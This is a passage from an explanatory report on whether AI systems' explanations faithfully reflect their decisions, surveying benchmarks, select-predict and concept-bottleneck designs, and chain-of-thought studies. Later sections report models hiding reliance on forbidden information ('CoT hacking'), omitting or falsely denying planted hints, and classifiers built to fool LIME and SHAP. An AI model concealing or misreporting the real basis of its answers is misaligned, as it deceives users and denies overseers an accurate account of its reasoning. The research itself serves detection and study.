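### Fifteen systems on the HotpotQA leaderboard

In a later study, reported in the same paper as the system-swap thought experiment, Schuff and colleagues tested the leaderboard's scores on more systems. They used ten real systems and five synthetic ones, which they made by combining gold, random or complete sets of sentences with gold or random answers. Seventy-five crowdworkers, five for each system, each rated 25 questions from a pool of 100. They rated whether each answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide this (*utility*) and whether it helped them understand how the system reached its answer (*consistency*). At the end they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

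Most of the correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5, where 1 means that two measures rank the systems identically. Schuff and colleagues also used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that tend to rise and fall together, and found four groups. The first contained the answer scores and people's ratings of answer correctness. The second contained explanation F1 and joint F1, but no human ratings. The third, a looser group, contained people's ratings of the explanations, LocA, joint precision and joint recall. The fourth contained measures of length. A developer who raises joint F1 therefore can't assume that any particular quality users care about has improved.

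Four of the synthetic systems show evaluation coupling very clearly. The ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Answers | Marked sentences | Answer F1 | Explanation F1 | Joint F1 | Consistency | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Gold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Gold | Random | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Random | Gold | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Random | Random | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

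The last three systems have different faults, but their joint F1 scores and consistency ratings are nearly the same. A developer couldn't tell from either measure whether to repair the answers or the explanations. The first and third systems mark the same gold sentences, but the third gives random answers instead of the gold ones, which lowered the consistency rating from 6.1 to 2.1. Utility stayed much higher, at 5.4, probably because the gold sentences helped people see that the answers were wrong.

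Reporting the two F1 scores separately would show where the systems in this table fail, but it would not measure faithfulness. The third system's answers are random strings of words from the articles, so no sentence can explain why it gave them, but its explanation F1 is still a perfect 1.00.

LocA also failed in some cases. The synthetic system that gave gold answers and marked every sentence, about 41 per question, had a LocA of 0.998 but an explanation F1 of only 0.12. Among the real systems, S2G-large had the fourth-highest joint F1 but the lowest LocA, at 0.12. People rated its explanations 6.1 for consistency. Its answers and marked sentences mostly matched the gold ones, so its explanations should usually have contained its answers. Schuff and colleagues did not know where in the text each answer came from, so they searched for matching words, and a difference in formatting might explain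 the low score.

They also examined whether joint F1 had become less informative as developers competed on it. In a moving 12-month window over about three years of submissions, its correlations with human ratings fell from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. They interpreted this as *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This explanation is plausible, but with ten real systems spread over three years, each window contains only a few, so the decline could partly reflect which systems happened to be in the sample.

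The ratings were noisy, with low agreement between workers. Eight systems, including the one that marked every sentence, had higher usability ratings than the gold annotations, but with five raters per system such differences may mean little. More importantly, Schuff and colleagues assumed that the explanations were faithful and studied only the quality that people can perceive. Their results show that overlap with gold explanations is a poor substitute for human ratings, and human ratings do not measure faithfulness.

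They recommend reporting several scores without averaging them. Systems can still be ranked in tiers, with the top tier containing those that no other system matches or beats on every score. When they ranked systems this way using the human ratings, the system with random answers and gold sentences reached the top tier, because its combination of low effort and short completion time was hard to beat. Readers still have to examine the separate scores, which preserve the information that joint F1 loses.

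### Counting explanations only when the answer is correct

Other benchmarks leave out explanations for wrong answers instead of comparing them with the gold explanations. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human-written explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a system has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The paper's network predicted the label and then wrote an explanation for it.

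The explanations had a BLEU score of 22.4, almost the same as the 22.5 that human explanations scored against each other. The researchers also read the outputs for the first 100 test examples. The network had predicted 80 labels correctly, but only 34.7 percent of the explanations for those 80 were correct, counting partial credit. The researchers concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers using the dataset compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand because the wording varies.

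Camburu and colleagues left out the other 20 because the generator receives the predicted label as its first word, and they reasoned that it would not produce a correct explanation when the label was wrong. This reasoning holds only if a correct explanation is a good argument for the right label, rather than a faithful account of the decision.

One of Camburu and colleagues' own examples shows what this rule can hide. The first sentence describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street and facing the camera, and the second says they are posing for a picture. According to the gold label, the first implies the second. The network labelled the pair neutral and explained that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean that the men are posing. Camburu and colleagues observed that the network had missed the words about the camera, but that its explanation was otherwise correct. They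 gave the explanation a score of 0, even though, if it was faithful, it pointed directly to the network's mistake.

Scoring explanations only when the answer is correct does keep accuracy separate from explanation quality. Camburu and colleagues tested the same network on two other datasets without retraining it. The network was slightly more accurate on the second dataset, labelling 57.2 percent of examples correctly, compared with 53.5 percent on the first. But among the correctly labelled examples they checked, only 1.9 percent of the explanations were correct for the second dataset, compared with 30.6 percent for the first.

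### Multiplying accuracy by explanation quality

Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, combined the two. Their benchmark covers systems that answer questions about images, or judge statements about them, and explain their answers in a sentence. A system's task score, *S_T*, is in most cases its accuracy. Its explanation score, *S_E*, is the average rating of its explanations where its answer was correct. The overall score is:

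S_O = S_T × S_E

This equals the average over all explanations when every explanation of a wrong answer gets 0. To obtain *S_E*, the researchers sampled 300 correct answers for each system and dataset and collected three ratings of each explanation. Raters first answered the question themselves, then said whether the explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as two-thirds, "weak no" as one-third and "no" as 0.

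Multiplying the task score by the explanation score can reverse the ranking of two systems' explanations. On VQA-X, a dataset of questions about photographs, a system called RVT had a higher explanation score than one called PJ-X (67.1 against 65.4). But RVT answered less accurately, with a task score of 68.6 against 76.4, so its overall score was lower (46.0 against 49.9). Of the four systems, RVT had the second-highest explanation score and the lowest overall score.

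Suppose the lender is choosing between two systems on this basis.

| | Accuracy | Explanation score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 80 | 56 |
| System B | 90% | 70 | 63 |
| System A after repairs to its decision network | 90% | 80 | 72 |

System B ranks first until the supplier of system A repairs system A's decision network. The repair raises system A's accuracy above 79 percent, which is enough to give it the higher overall score, even though its explanations are no better than before.

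Kayser and colleagues had two reasons for their method. Following earlier work, they adopted "for now" the simplified assumption that an explanation is always false when it justifies an incorrect answer. They also didn't want to favor a system that produced a few good explanations but neglected the task. The second reason makes sense for anyone choosing a whole product, such as a lender who needs good decisions as well as good explanations. But an overall score built this way can't be read as a measure of the explanations.

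An explanation score averaged only over correct answers still depends on accuracy. Suppose half of the applications are easy and half are hard, and two systems' explanations would each score 90 on the easy ones and 50 on the hard ones. The first system answers only the easy half correctly, so its explanation score is 90. The second answers everything correctly, so its score is 70. The more accurate system seems to explain worse because its score includes the hard cases. Multiplying each score by the system's accuracy reverses the ranking, to 45 against 70. Neither pair of scores shows that the explanations are equally good.

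Kayser and colleagues knew that their systems would be rated on different questions. They shuffled each test set once and rated each system on the first 300 questions it answered correctly, which increased the overlap. They decided against using only questions that every system had answered correctly, because the weakest system would then determine which questions counted, and future systems might get some of them wrong.

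Ratings restricted to correct answers still don't test faithfulness. RVT made little use of the image, yet its explanations scored higher on average than those of two of the other three systems. Kayser and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2, the language model that wrote RVT's explanations, which could learn to make them convincing without relying much on the image. They leave faithfulness to future work.

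Automatic scores did not solve this problem. The best score had a correlation of only 0.29 with the human ratings across 3,566 explanations. One reason is that a question can have several good explanations. A girl in a picture might be happy "because she has a big smile on her face" or "because her team just scored a goal", and the two share very few words.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use the older convention. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) tests whether small changes to the input make explanations inconsistent. It reports "unfiltered" scores for all explanations and "filtered" scores for only those that accompany correct answers. Reporting both at least lets readers see how much the filter changes the scores.

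*Believing without Seeing* (2025) instructs raters to check whether the details in the explanation match the image, not whether the answer is correct. It also lists wrong answers whose explanations received high scores for quality. e-ViL's overall score would be 0 in these cases. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a tool for inspecting explanations that lets users filter by whether the prediction is correct and, separately, by the explanation's scores. One participant in its user study repeatedly combined the two filters.

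Three works are too few to establish what most current benchmarks do, but they show that researchers can keep correctness separate from explanation quality. The newer scores still don't measure faithfulness, because an explanation can match the image even if the system based its answer on something else.

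## How can the way an explanation is produced let it depart from the decision?

An explanation can reliably match a decision process only if the explanation generator receives information about that process and has to use it. Self-explaining systems give their generators very different information, so their explanations depart from decisions in different ways.

### Expert systems with reconstructed explanations

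An expert system draws conclusions from rules that its developers have collected from specialists and textbooks. Mycin, a medical expert system from the 1970s, was one of the first to explain its conclusions. It answered users' "why" and "how" questions from a trace, a record of the steps it had taken. A trace may leave things out, but the steps it contains did happen.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. They thought a good explanation often has to reorganize the line of reasoning and add information, so they made explanation a separate problem-solving process. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the result of this process the "line of explanation." It joins some steps of the system's reasoning with plausible connections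 that the system may never have made. Wick also suggests that if the reasoning is too complicated for a user, the explanation could present an easier approach instead.

Wick supports this by comparing expert systems with human experts. People forget many details of how they solved a problem, so they explain it by combining a partial memory with other knowledge, such as textbook material. He thinks the freedom to do this may partly account for the high quality of human explanations. But it also allows a human expert to give an excellent explanation that doesn't describe how they solved the problem.

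Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, separated explanation from reasoning completely. Their tool, RIETO, explains plans for cutting a metal part on a lathe. It receives a description of the part, the finished plan and a collection of rules, but no trace of the reasoning behind the plan. If a user asks why the plan sets a certain cutting speed, RIETO finds the rules about cutting speed, keeps those that apply to the part and agree with the plan, and displays the most specific one. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that selecting rules that agree with the plan biases the explanation in the plan's favour.

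They also ask whether such an explanation deceives the user. They concede that developers need a trace to check the system, but argue that an end user mainly wants to know whether the plan is good. They consider arguments drawn from all the available rules more useful for this than a record of the rules the planner applied. RIETO can also criticize a plan. If the applicable rules recommend a different cutting speed, it displays them and reports that it can't justify the one in the plan.

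If the lender used a similar tool, it would find no rule to support refusing the electrician, whose debts are well under the limit, so the lender would discover the mistake. For the van buyer, the tool would find the 40 percent limit and justify a refusal that the network had based on her address. A reconstructed explanation can therefore reveal a wrong answer but not a right answer reached for a bad reason. RIETO can also justify a plan that a person wrote, which shows that its explanations don't depend on how the plan was produced.

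### Generators trained on human sentences

A neural network has no list of rules to trace. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) instead trained a network to write sentences about photographs of 200 species of bird. A classifier predicts the species, and a generator receives that prediction along with the visual features the classifier extracted. The generator might then write that a bird is a western grebe because of its long white neck and red eye.

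Training had two aims. The first was to predict each word of the sentences that people had written about the picture. The second was to mention details that distinguish the species. For this, a separate network tried to identify the species from the generated sentence alone, and the generator received a reward equal to the probability that this network gave to the correct species:

R = p(correct species | sentence)

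Neither aim depends on how the classifier reached its prediction. The generator receives the classifier's features but not how much each one contributed to the label. If the classifier had learned to recognize grebes by the water around them, training would still have rewarded the generator for mentioning a red eye. The people who wrote the training sentences were only describing birds, not explaining a classification.

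Hendricks and colleagues trained one version of the generator that received only the label and another that received only the picture. They scored both with METEOR and CIDEr, which measure how closely a sentence matches human descriptions of the same picture. The label-only version scored slightly higher on both METEOR (27.9 against 27.7) and CIDEr (43.8 against 42.0). The full system scored 29.2 and 56.7, so the picture did add information. But a generator given only the species can write a sentence that fits many pictures of that species.

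The researchers also gave the full system false labels. When they labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a much more colourful bird, the label led the generator to mention a red belly and a blue head that were not in the picture.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished *introspection* explanations, which describe the classifier's computation ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from *justification* explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the answer. They claimed only to produce justifications, which they chose because people without knowledge of computer vision may find them more useful. This is reasonable for someone learning to identify birds, since the red eye is a good reason to call the bird a grebe whatever the classifier did. But the word "because" misleads anyone inspecting the classifier, since the classifier may not have used the red eye.

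In a follow-up paper, *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to stop explanations from mentioning details missing from the picture. They observed that if an attribute is common in a species, a generator may learn to mention it without looking at the image. They sampled 100 sentences from the earlier generator, split each into phrases such as "red beak", and used another network to locate each phrase in the picture. A "phrase-critic" then scored how well the phrases matched the picture, and the system chose the highest-scoring sentence that was also fluent. To train the critic, they made false sentences by changing details in true ones, such as "yellow belly" to "yellow beak".

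Crowdworkers judged the sentences for 2,000 images. According to the paper's results table, they found every phrase correct in 62 percent of the sentences the critic chose, compared with 52 percent for the earlier system. The critic made the sentences more accurate, but it compared them with the picture, not with the classifier's reasons.

The system in the same paper also produces what the paper calls counterfactual explanations. For example, it explains that a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because the auklet lacks a long flat bill. It finds this reason by taking phrases that describe a similar-looking cormorant and choosing the one that fits the auklet worst. It does not check whether the classifier would change its answer for an auklet with a long flat bill.

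### Select-predict models

Another approach is to restrict what the decision can use. In a *select-predict* model, a selector reads the whole text and marks some of the words, and a predictor then receives only the marked words. Schuff and colleagues' Select & Forget design used a similar idea for whole sentences. If *x* is the text, the model's answer is:

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

The selector *m_s* marks each word 1 or 0, the operation ⊙ removes the words marked 0, and the predictor *m_p* answers from the remaining words.

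One strength of this design is that the predictor cannot have read a word that the selector removed. It also helps developers debug. If the model makes a mistake, they can see whether the selector picked the wrong words or the predictor drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones.

The weakness of this method is that the selector reads the whole input and can signal its own decision through the words it marks. Suppose the lender's selector marks words from the first half of an application when it favours approval and from the second half when it favours refusal. The predictor could learn to answer from the position of the marks and ignore the words. The predictor would still receive only the marked words, but a person reading them would misunderstand how they affected the answer.

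Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* calls this a *Trojan explanation*, one that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. Besides information carried by the position of the marks, the paper describes arbitrary codes, such as marking commas for one answer and full stops for another. A third type relies on the predictor's default answer. If the predictor answers "decline" whenever it sees no evidence for approval, the selector can cause a refusal by marking nothing relevant. Ordinary training doesn't prevent any of these, because a code that leads to the right answer scores as well as a sensible selection.

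To see whether the marks contain such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict a select-predict model's answers from the positions of its marks, without the words. For an early select-predict method, this network was right 69 percent of the time on film reviews, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and 41 percent on news articles in four categories, where guessing would be right 25 percent. For a method that trains the selector and predictor separately, the results were closer to chance, at 54 and 35 percent.

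They point out that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions. Some of the information could be harmless. If people who enjoyed a film tend to give their opinion at the end of their reviews, a selector that simply marks opinions will put its marks in different places for good and bad reviews. But the experiment shows that a code was available to the predictors, which is enough to undermine the guarantee the design seemed to offer.

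A selector can also mislead without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but complains that it is too short, using the word "disappointed". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, and its decision would change if the word were "Hawaii". But its training also rewards marking the words that people would mark, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. So the selector marks "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative".

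The predictor did base its answer on the word "disappointed", but the selector marked that word only because it had already classified the review as negative. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as a hidden predict-select-predict chain, in which the decisive prediction comes before the selection. In the van buyer's case, the selector could likewise predict refusal from "Northgate" and pass on only the sentence about her debts.

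Select-predict models also tend to be less accurate. On the film reviews, three of them made 13 to 22 percent more errors than comparable networks that read the full text.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose an alternative called *predict-select-verify*. The predictor first answers from the full text. The selector then chooses some of the words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The explanation now implies only that the chosen words support the answer, not that they were its whole basis. The selector can't influence the answer, because the predictor has already given it, and accuracy doesn't suffer.

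The check would catch the wrong explanation for the van buyer. The network would have approved her at any other address, so it should approve her when given only the sentence about her debts, and the system would then reject that sentence as an explanation of the refusal. But another network might refuse her for either her debts or her address alone. Both explanations would then pass the check, and a selector trained to choose explanations that underwriters like would always choose her debts.

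### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* passes the decision through named concepts instead of selected words. In the lender's version, one network would read the application and give scores between 0 and 1 for concepts such as "heavy debts", "missed payments" and "stable job". A second, smaller network would then make the decision using only these scores, which serve as the explanation.

This design has an advantage over an explanation written after the decision, because changing a score can change the answer. An underwriter who knows that the applicant has had the same employer for six years can correct a low score for "stable job" and see what the system then decides. She can also check most of the concept scores against the file.

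The scores can carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose the lender trains both networks together to reproduce its old decisions, which were biased against Northgate. The first network might learn to give people with steady jobs a "stable job" score of 0.91 if they live in Northgate and 0.98 if they live elsewhere. An underwriter would read both scores as "yes". But the second network could learn to refuse applicants who score below 0.95, so the address would affect the decision even though no concept mentions it.

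If the first network is trained separately, on scores that people have assigned, its training no longer favors passing on the address to improve the decision. However, the score may still contain some information about the address. If people in Northgate had less stable jobs on average in the training data, the network might use the address to estimate job stability.

The lender could also round each score to 0 or 1. The address could then affect the decision only by changing a "yes" to a "no", which an underwriter might notice. This protection is weaker if there are many concepts or if they are vague. Twenty yes-or-no concepts allow more than a million combinations, many of which would rarely occur naturally and could serve as a code. If one of the concepts is "financially responsible", no document in the file will show whether the score is wrong.

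A related problem had already appeared in neural module networks, which answer a question by connecting small networks with assigned roles. The diagram of connections describes the computation correctly, but *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* cites work that considered such diagrams unfaithful when a component did not behave as its name suggested. The same objection applies to a concept called "stable job" if its score partly measures where someone lives.

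### Language models that explain themselves

When a user asks a language model to explain an answer it has given, the model continues the text. Its input now includes the application and the word "Decline", and it writes reasons that are likely to follow them. The bird generator was similar in that it received a picture and a label. Even if the model has access to information about how it decided, ordinary training doesn't require it to use that information. Its training data contains many explanations of why lenders refuse people with heavy debts, so it can write a plausible explanation without it.

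A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written after the answer, because it can affect the answer. Many developers ask for one because it makes answers more accurate, and this improvement is evidence that the written steps often do affect the answer.

But the steps don't necessarily cause the answer, because the model also reads the application. It may have enough information to settle on a refusal before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning may then only lead up to that refusal. Or the address could influence the reasoning itself. The model might give a lot of weight to two missed payments for someone in Northgate and dismiss them for someone who lives elsewhere. The answer would then depend on the written steps, but the steps wouldn't mention that the address had influenced them.

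A model's answer is more likely to depend on its written reasoning when it can't do the task without writing. A typical language model performs a fixed number of sequential operations for each word it produces. If a problem needs a longer sequence, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them again, as a person does with a long multiplication. A model can compare 45 percent with a limit of 40 without writing anything. Working out what an applicant will owe after five years of changing interest rates and missed payments is much harder, and a model that gets this right has probably used the figures it wrote.

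A small model may need a chain of thought for a task that a larger model can do without one. A shortcut can also make the steps unnecessary. If the applicant's file already contains the final balance, the model can copy it and write a calculation that leads to the same figure. Even when the model does need the steps, they explain only the part of the decision that required them. The calculation might give the correct balance without showing why the model considered it too high.

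### Reasoning as code

Running the written steps as a program makes the answer depend on them. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a language model translates the question into code or another formal language, and a separate program executes the translation to produce the answer. For the loan, the code would divide debt payments by income and print "Decline" if the result exceeded 0.40.

When a model writes code and running that code produces the answer, there is a stronger guarantee than with ordinary chain of thought that the stated steps determined the answer. The model cannot write the correct calculation and then give an answer that differs from its result. Anyone can also run the code again or change a figure to see the effect.

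The guarantee applies only after the language model has written the code, and it doesn't explain why the model chose that code. Suppose an applicant earns $3,000 a month before tax and $2,500 after tax, and pays $1,100 on debts. Her payments are 37 percent of her income before tax and 44 percent after it. If the model writes code that uses income after tax for people in Northgate and income before tax for everyone else, she will be refused only if she lives in Northgate. Each program would look sensible on its own, so an underwriter would have to compare programs for different applicants to notice the pattern. Even then, the code wouldn't show why the model treated Northgate differently.

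The model may also add comments to explain the code. The computer ignores comments when it runs the program, so a comment such as "the policy requires income after tax" is no more guaranteed to be faithful than any other sentence the model writes.

### What human approval selects for

The designs described so far allow unfaithful explanations. Whether a generator produces them also depends on what its developers reward, and developers often reward explanations that people like.

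*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes two strategies for producing explanations. A *descriptive* strategy matches the explanation to the system as closely as the explanation's format allows, for example by finding the small decision tree that best imitates a network. A *persuasive* strategy gives up some of this accuracy to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or way of thinking. Herman uses "persuasive" more broadly than usual, to include shortening an explanation so that someone can understand it.

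Being persuasive in this sense can be justified. If a decision tree with 40 levels describes a network accurately, few people will be able to use it, and one with ten levels may teach them more. Herman worries that human evaluation doesn't distinguish helpful simplification from telling people what they expect. She cites findings that users better understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, at some point an explanation will score better by resembling the user's mistaken idea than by resembling the system.

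One of her proposals is to add the user's expectations to the training objective explicitly, so that developers can control their influence. The added term is:

C × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

Here *C* represents how strongly the user trusts their own judgement, from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer combines this with an ordinary squared-error term for matching the network. The network gives an applicant from Northgate a 20 percent chance of approval, and the underwriter expects 80 percent. The prediction that minimizes the total is (20 + 80C) / (1 + C). With *C* at 0, the explanation correctly predicts 20 percent. With *C* at 0.5 it predicts 40 percent, and with *C* at 1 it predicts 50 percent, halfway between the network's figure and the underwriter's mistaken one. Optimizing for human approval can have the same effect without anyone choosing a value for *C*.

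Herman also suggested that this could happen across a research field. Researchers publish the methods that score best with users, and others copy them, so a preference for agreeable explanations could build up even if nobody intended it. She would rather produce the most accurate explanation first and simplify it in a separate step, so that researchers could measure how much accuracy is lost with each simplification. Her paper reports no experiments.

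Developers now train language models directly on human approval. In preference training, people compare responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This helps because people tend to prefer correct answers and clear explanations. But the reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it cannot check whether the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

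In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied what this does to chains of thought. In their "Math Book" setting, a language model answered algebra problems. Its prompt contained a collection of solved problems, including the one it had to answer, and told it not to use the solutions. In "BiasQA", the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and the prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes.

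Ferreira and colleagues first compared a reward model's scores for different responses to the maths problems. Correct answers scored higher than wrong ones. Among correct answers, those that admitted using a solution the model had been told not to use scored lower than those that did not mention it. A human judge might well mark them down too, since the admission shows that the model disobeyed an instruction. A model therefore scores highest by using the forbidden solution without mentioning it, which the researchers call "CoT hacking".

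The researchers then used the reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. In Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while the share of responses that mentioned using the solutions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. Most of the improvement in accuracy probably came from choosing better answers in general rather than from hidden copying, because replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem lowered accuracy by 18.8 points without the selection and by 15.0 points with it.

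The BiasQA results are more convincing. The rate of stereotypical answers rose from 56.7 to 72.4 percent, and the gap between that rate and the rate with the profession removed grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions also rose, but only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent.

In the main experiment, Ferreira and colleagues trained the language model on these preferences. They sampled ten responses to each prompt, then trained the model to make the highest-reward response more likely and the lowest-reward one less likely. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer was correct or stereotypical and changed when they removed the solution or profession, but the chain of thought had not acknowledged using it. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations for two reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters. The columns marked "with warning" show results for a remedy they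 also tested.

| | Before training | 8B reward model | 8B with warning | 27B reward model | 27B with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, one answer | 24.8 | 25.7 | 22.8 | 27.2 | 23.6 |
| Math Book, majority of 16 | 27.2 | 34.0 | 31.6 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
| BiasQA, one answer | 13.7 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 20.8 | 12.3 |
| BiasQA, majority of 16 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 11.7 |

Ordinary preference training increased unfaithfulness in six of the eight comparisons. Both exceptions were in BiasQA with the smaller reward model, while the larger one increased unfaithfulness considerably in the same setting. The effect therefore depends on which responses a particular reward model scores highly. Both settings were designed to make getting a high score conflict with following an instruction, so the figures don't show how often ordinary preference training increases unfaithfulness.

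The remedy gives the reward model some information about the decision process. The researchers remove the solution or profession from the prompt and run the language model again. If it no longer gives the correct or stereotypical answer, they add a sentence to the original response stating that the model used the forbidden information. The reward model can then penalize the response even if the chain of thought shows no sign of that use. The remedy reduced unfaithfulness compared with ordinary preference training in every row of the table, although in Math Book the majority answers remained less faithful than before training.

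They add the same sentence to responses that had already admitted using the information, so an honest admission should be penalized less than before. Admissions generally became more common after training with the warnings. But the method works only if someone knows which information to remove. The lender would have to suspect that applicants' addresses mattered before it could use the method to discourage decisions based on them.

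## What do explanations say when the real basis of a decision is known?

We know why the network refused the van buyer because the example states that it based the decision on her address. Researchers can learn similar things about real systems by damaging a network, building one that follows a rule they chose, planting a cue in a network's input, or tracing its computation. They can then compare a reasonable explanation with what they know about the decision.

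### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of drawing saliency maps, which are heat maps for images. They drew maps for trained image classifiers, then replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage. By the end, a network has lost everything it learned, so a map that depends on that learning should look very different.

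Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed this test because their maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomized. Grad-CAM on its own passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's score.

The results for integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, were harder to interpret. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of a large classifier, the outline of a bird was still visible in the method's map. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, had changed. When pixels were ranked with their signs included, the ranking stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A person looking at the map would probably notice the bird and miss the change in signs.

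The outline remains because the method multiplies a measure of the network's sensitivity by the image. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their product is zero whatever the network does. The map can highlight only the strokes of the digit, so it seems to show that the network relies on the right pixels.

In a second test, the researchers trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized these labels, reaching more than 95 percent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

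Adebayo and colleagues got partway to the test that Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of, by starting with a network they knew to be faulty. If a method draws the same sensible map for a trained network and a random one, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a method can respond to the weights and still misdescribe their effect.

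### Models built to follow a known rule

Wang and Wang instead used a model whose faithful explanation they knew. Their linear model classifies handwritten digits by multiplying the value of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. The list of these products is the whole computation, so it is a faithful explanation. It scored 100 percent on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most important pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object.

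They then changed the weights for the top left pixel so that it contributed more to every digit's score than any other pixel did. This raised all the scores equally, so no classification changed and accuracy stayed at 79.51 percent. The explanation was as faithful as before, but its Pointing Game score fell to 0 solely because of the pixel's location. One could argue that an explanation of why the model chose a 3 over a 7 should leave out a pixel that raises both scores equally, but the Pointing Game doesn't measure that.

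Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built biased classifiers whose explanations would look innocent. LIME probes a system with altered inputs, many of which don't resemble real ones. A dishonest lender could train a detector to recognize these altered applications, apply a harmless rule to whatever it flags, and reject real applicants based on their district. LIME would then mostly describe the harmless rule. This shows that a developer can hide a bias from an explanation method, but not how often explanations conceal a bias that nobody tried to hide.

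### Hints in the prompt

With language models, researchers usually plant the cue in the prompt. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024), an essay that defends chains of thought, the paper found that the feature affected the answer without appearing in the chain of thought. Someone who read only the chain of thought would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the suggestion.

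Later studies tested *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In the best known, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In those cases, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader could not take length as a sign of candour. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, the models still mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

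*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models sometimes denied seeing a hint, rather than just leaving it out. In these cases, a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but used the hint in its answer. Such a statement is false, however complete we expect explanations to be.

Reasoning models nevertheless did better than non-reasoning models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested three reasoning models on questions with cues in the prompt. When a cue influenced its answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. All the non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described cues much less reliably than the reasoning models. Chua and Evans also found evidence that training with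 reward models makes responses less faithful, which fits the later results of Ferreira and colleagues.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the Anthropic study on 12 reasoning models with published weights. He used 300 questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer.

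Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The table gives the results for the five text hints.

| What the hint told the model | Answers that changed to the hinted one | Share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had obtained the answer by unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
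| The automated grading system expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A data tag listed this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| **All five** | **10,276** | **69.7%** |

Young had expected the models' explanations to mention subtle hints, such as the data tag, less often than obvious ones. Instead, they mentioned hints that exerted social pressure least often and hints that involved breaking a rule most often. This is more encouraging for someone trying to catch a model cheating than for a lender, because the influence of an applicant's address is probably more like social pressure than like rule-breaking.

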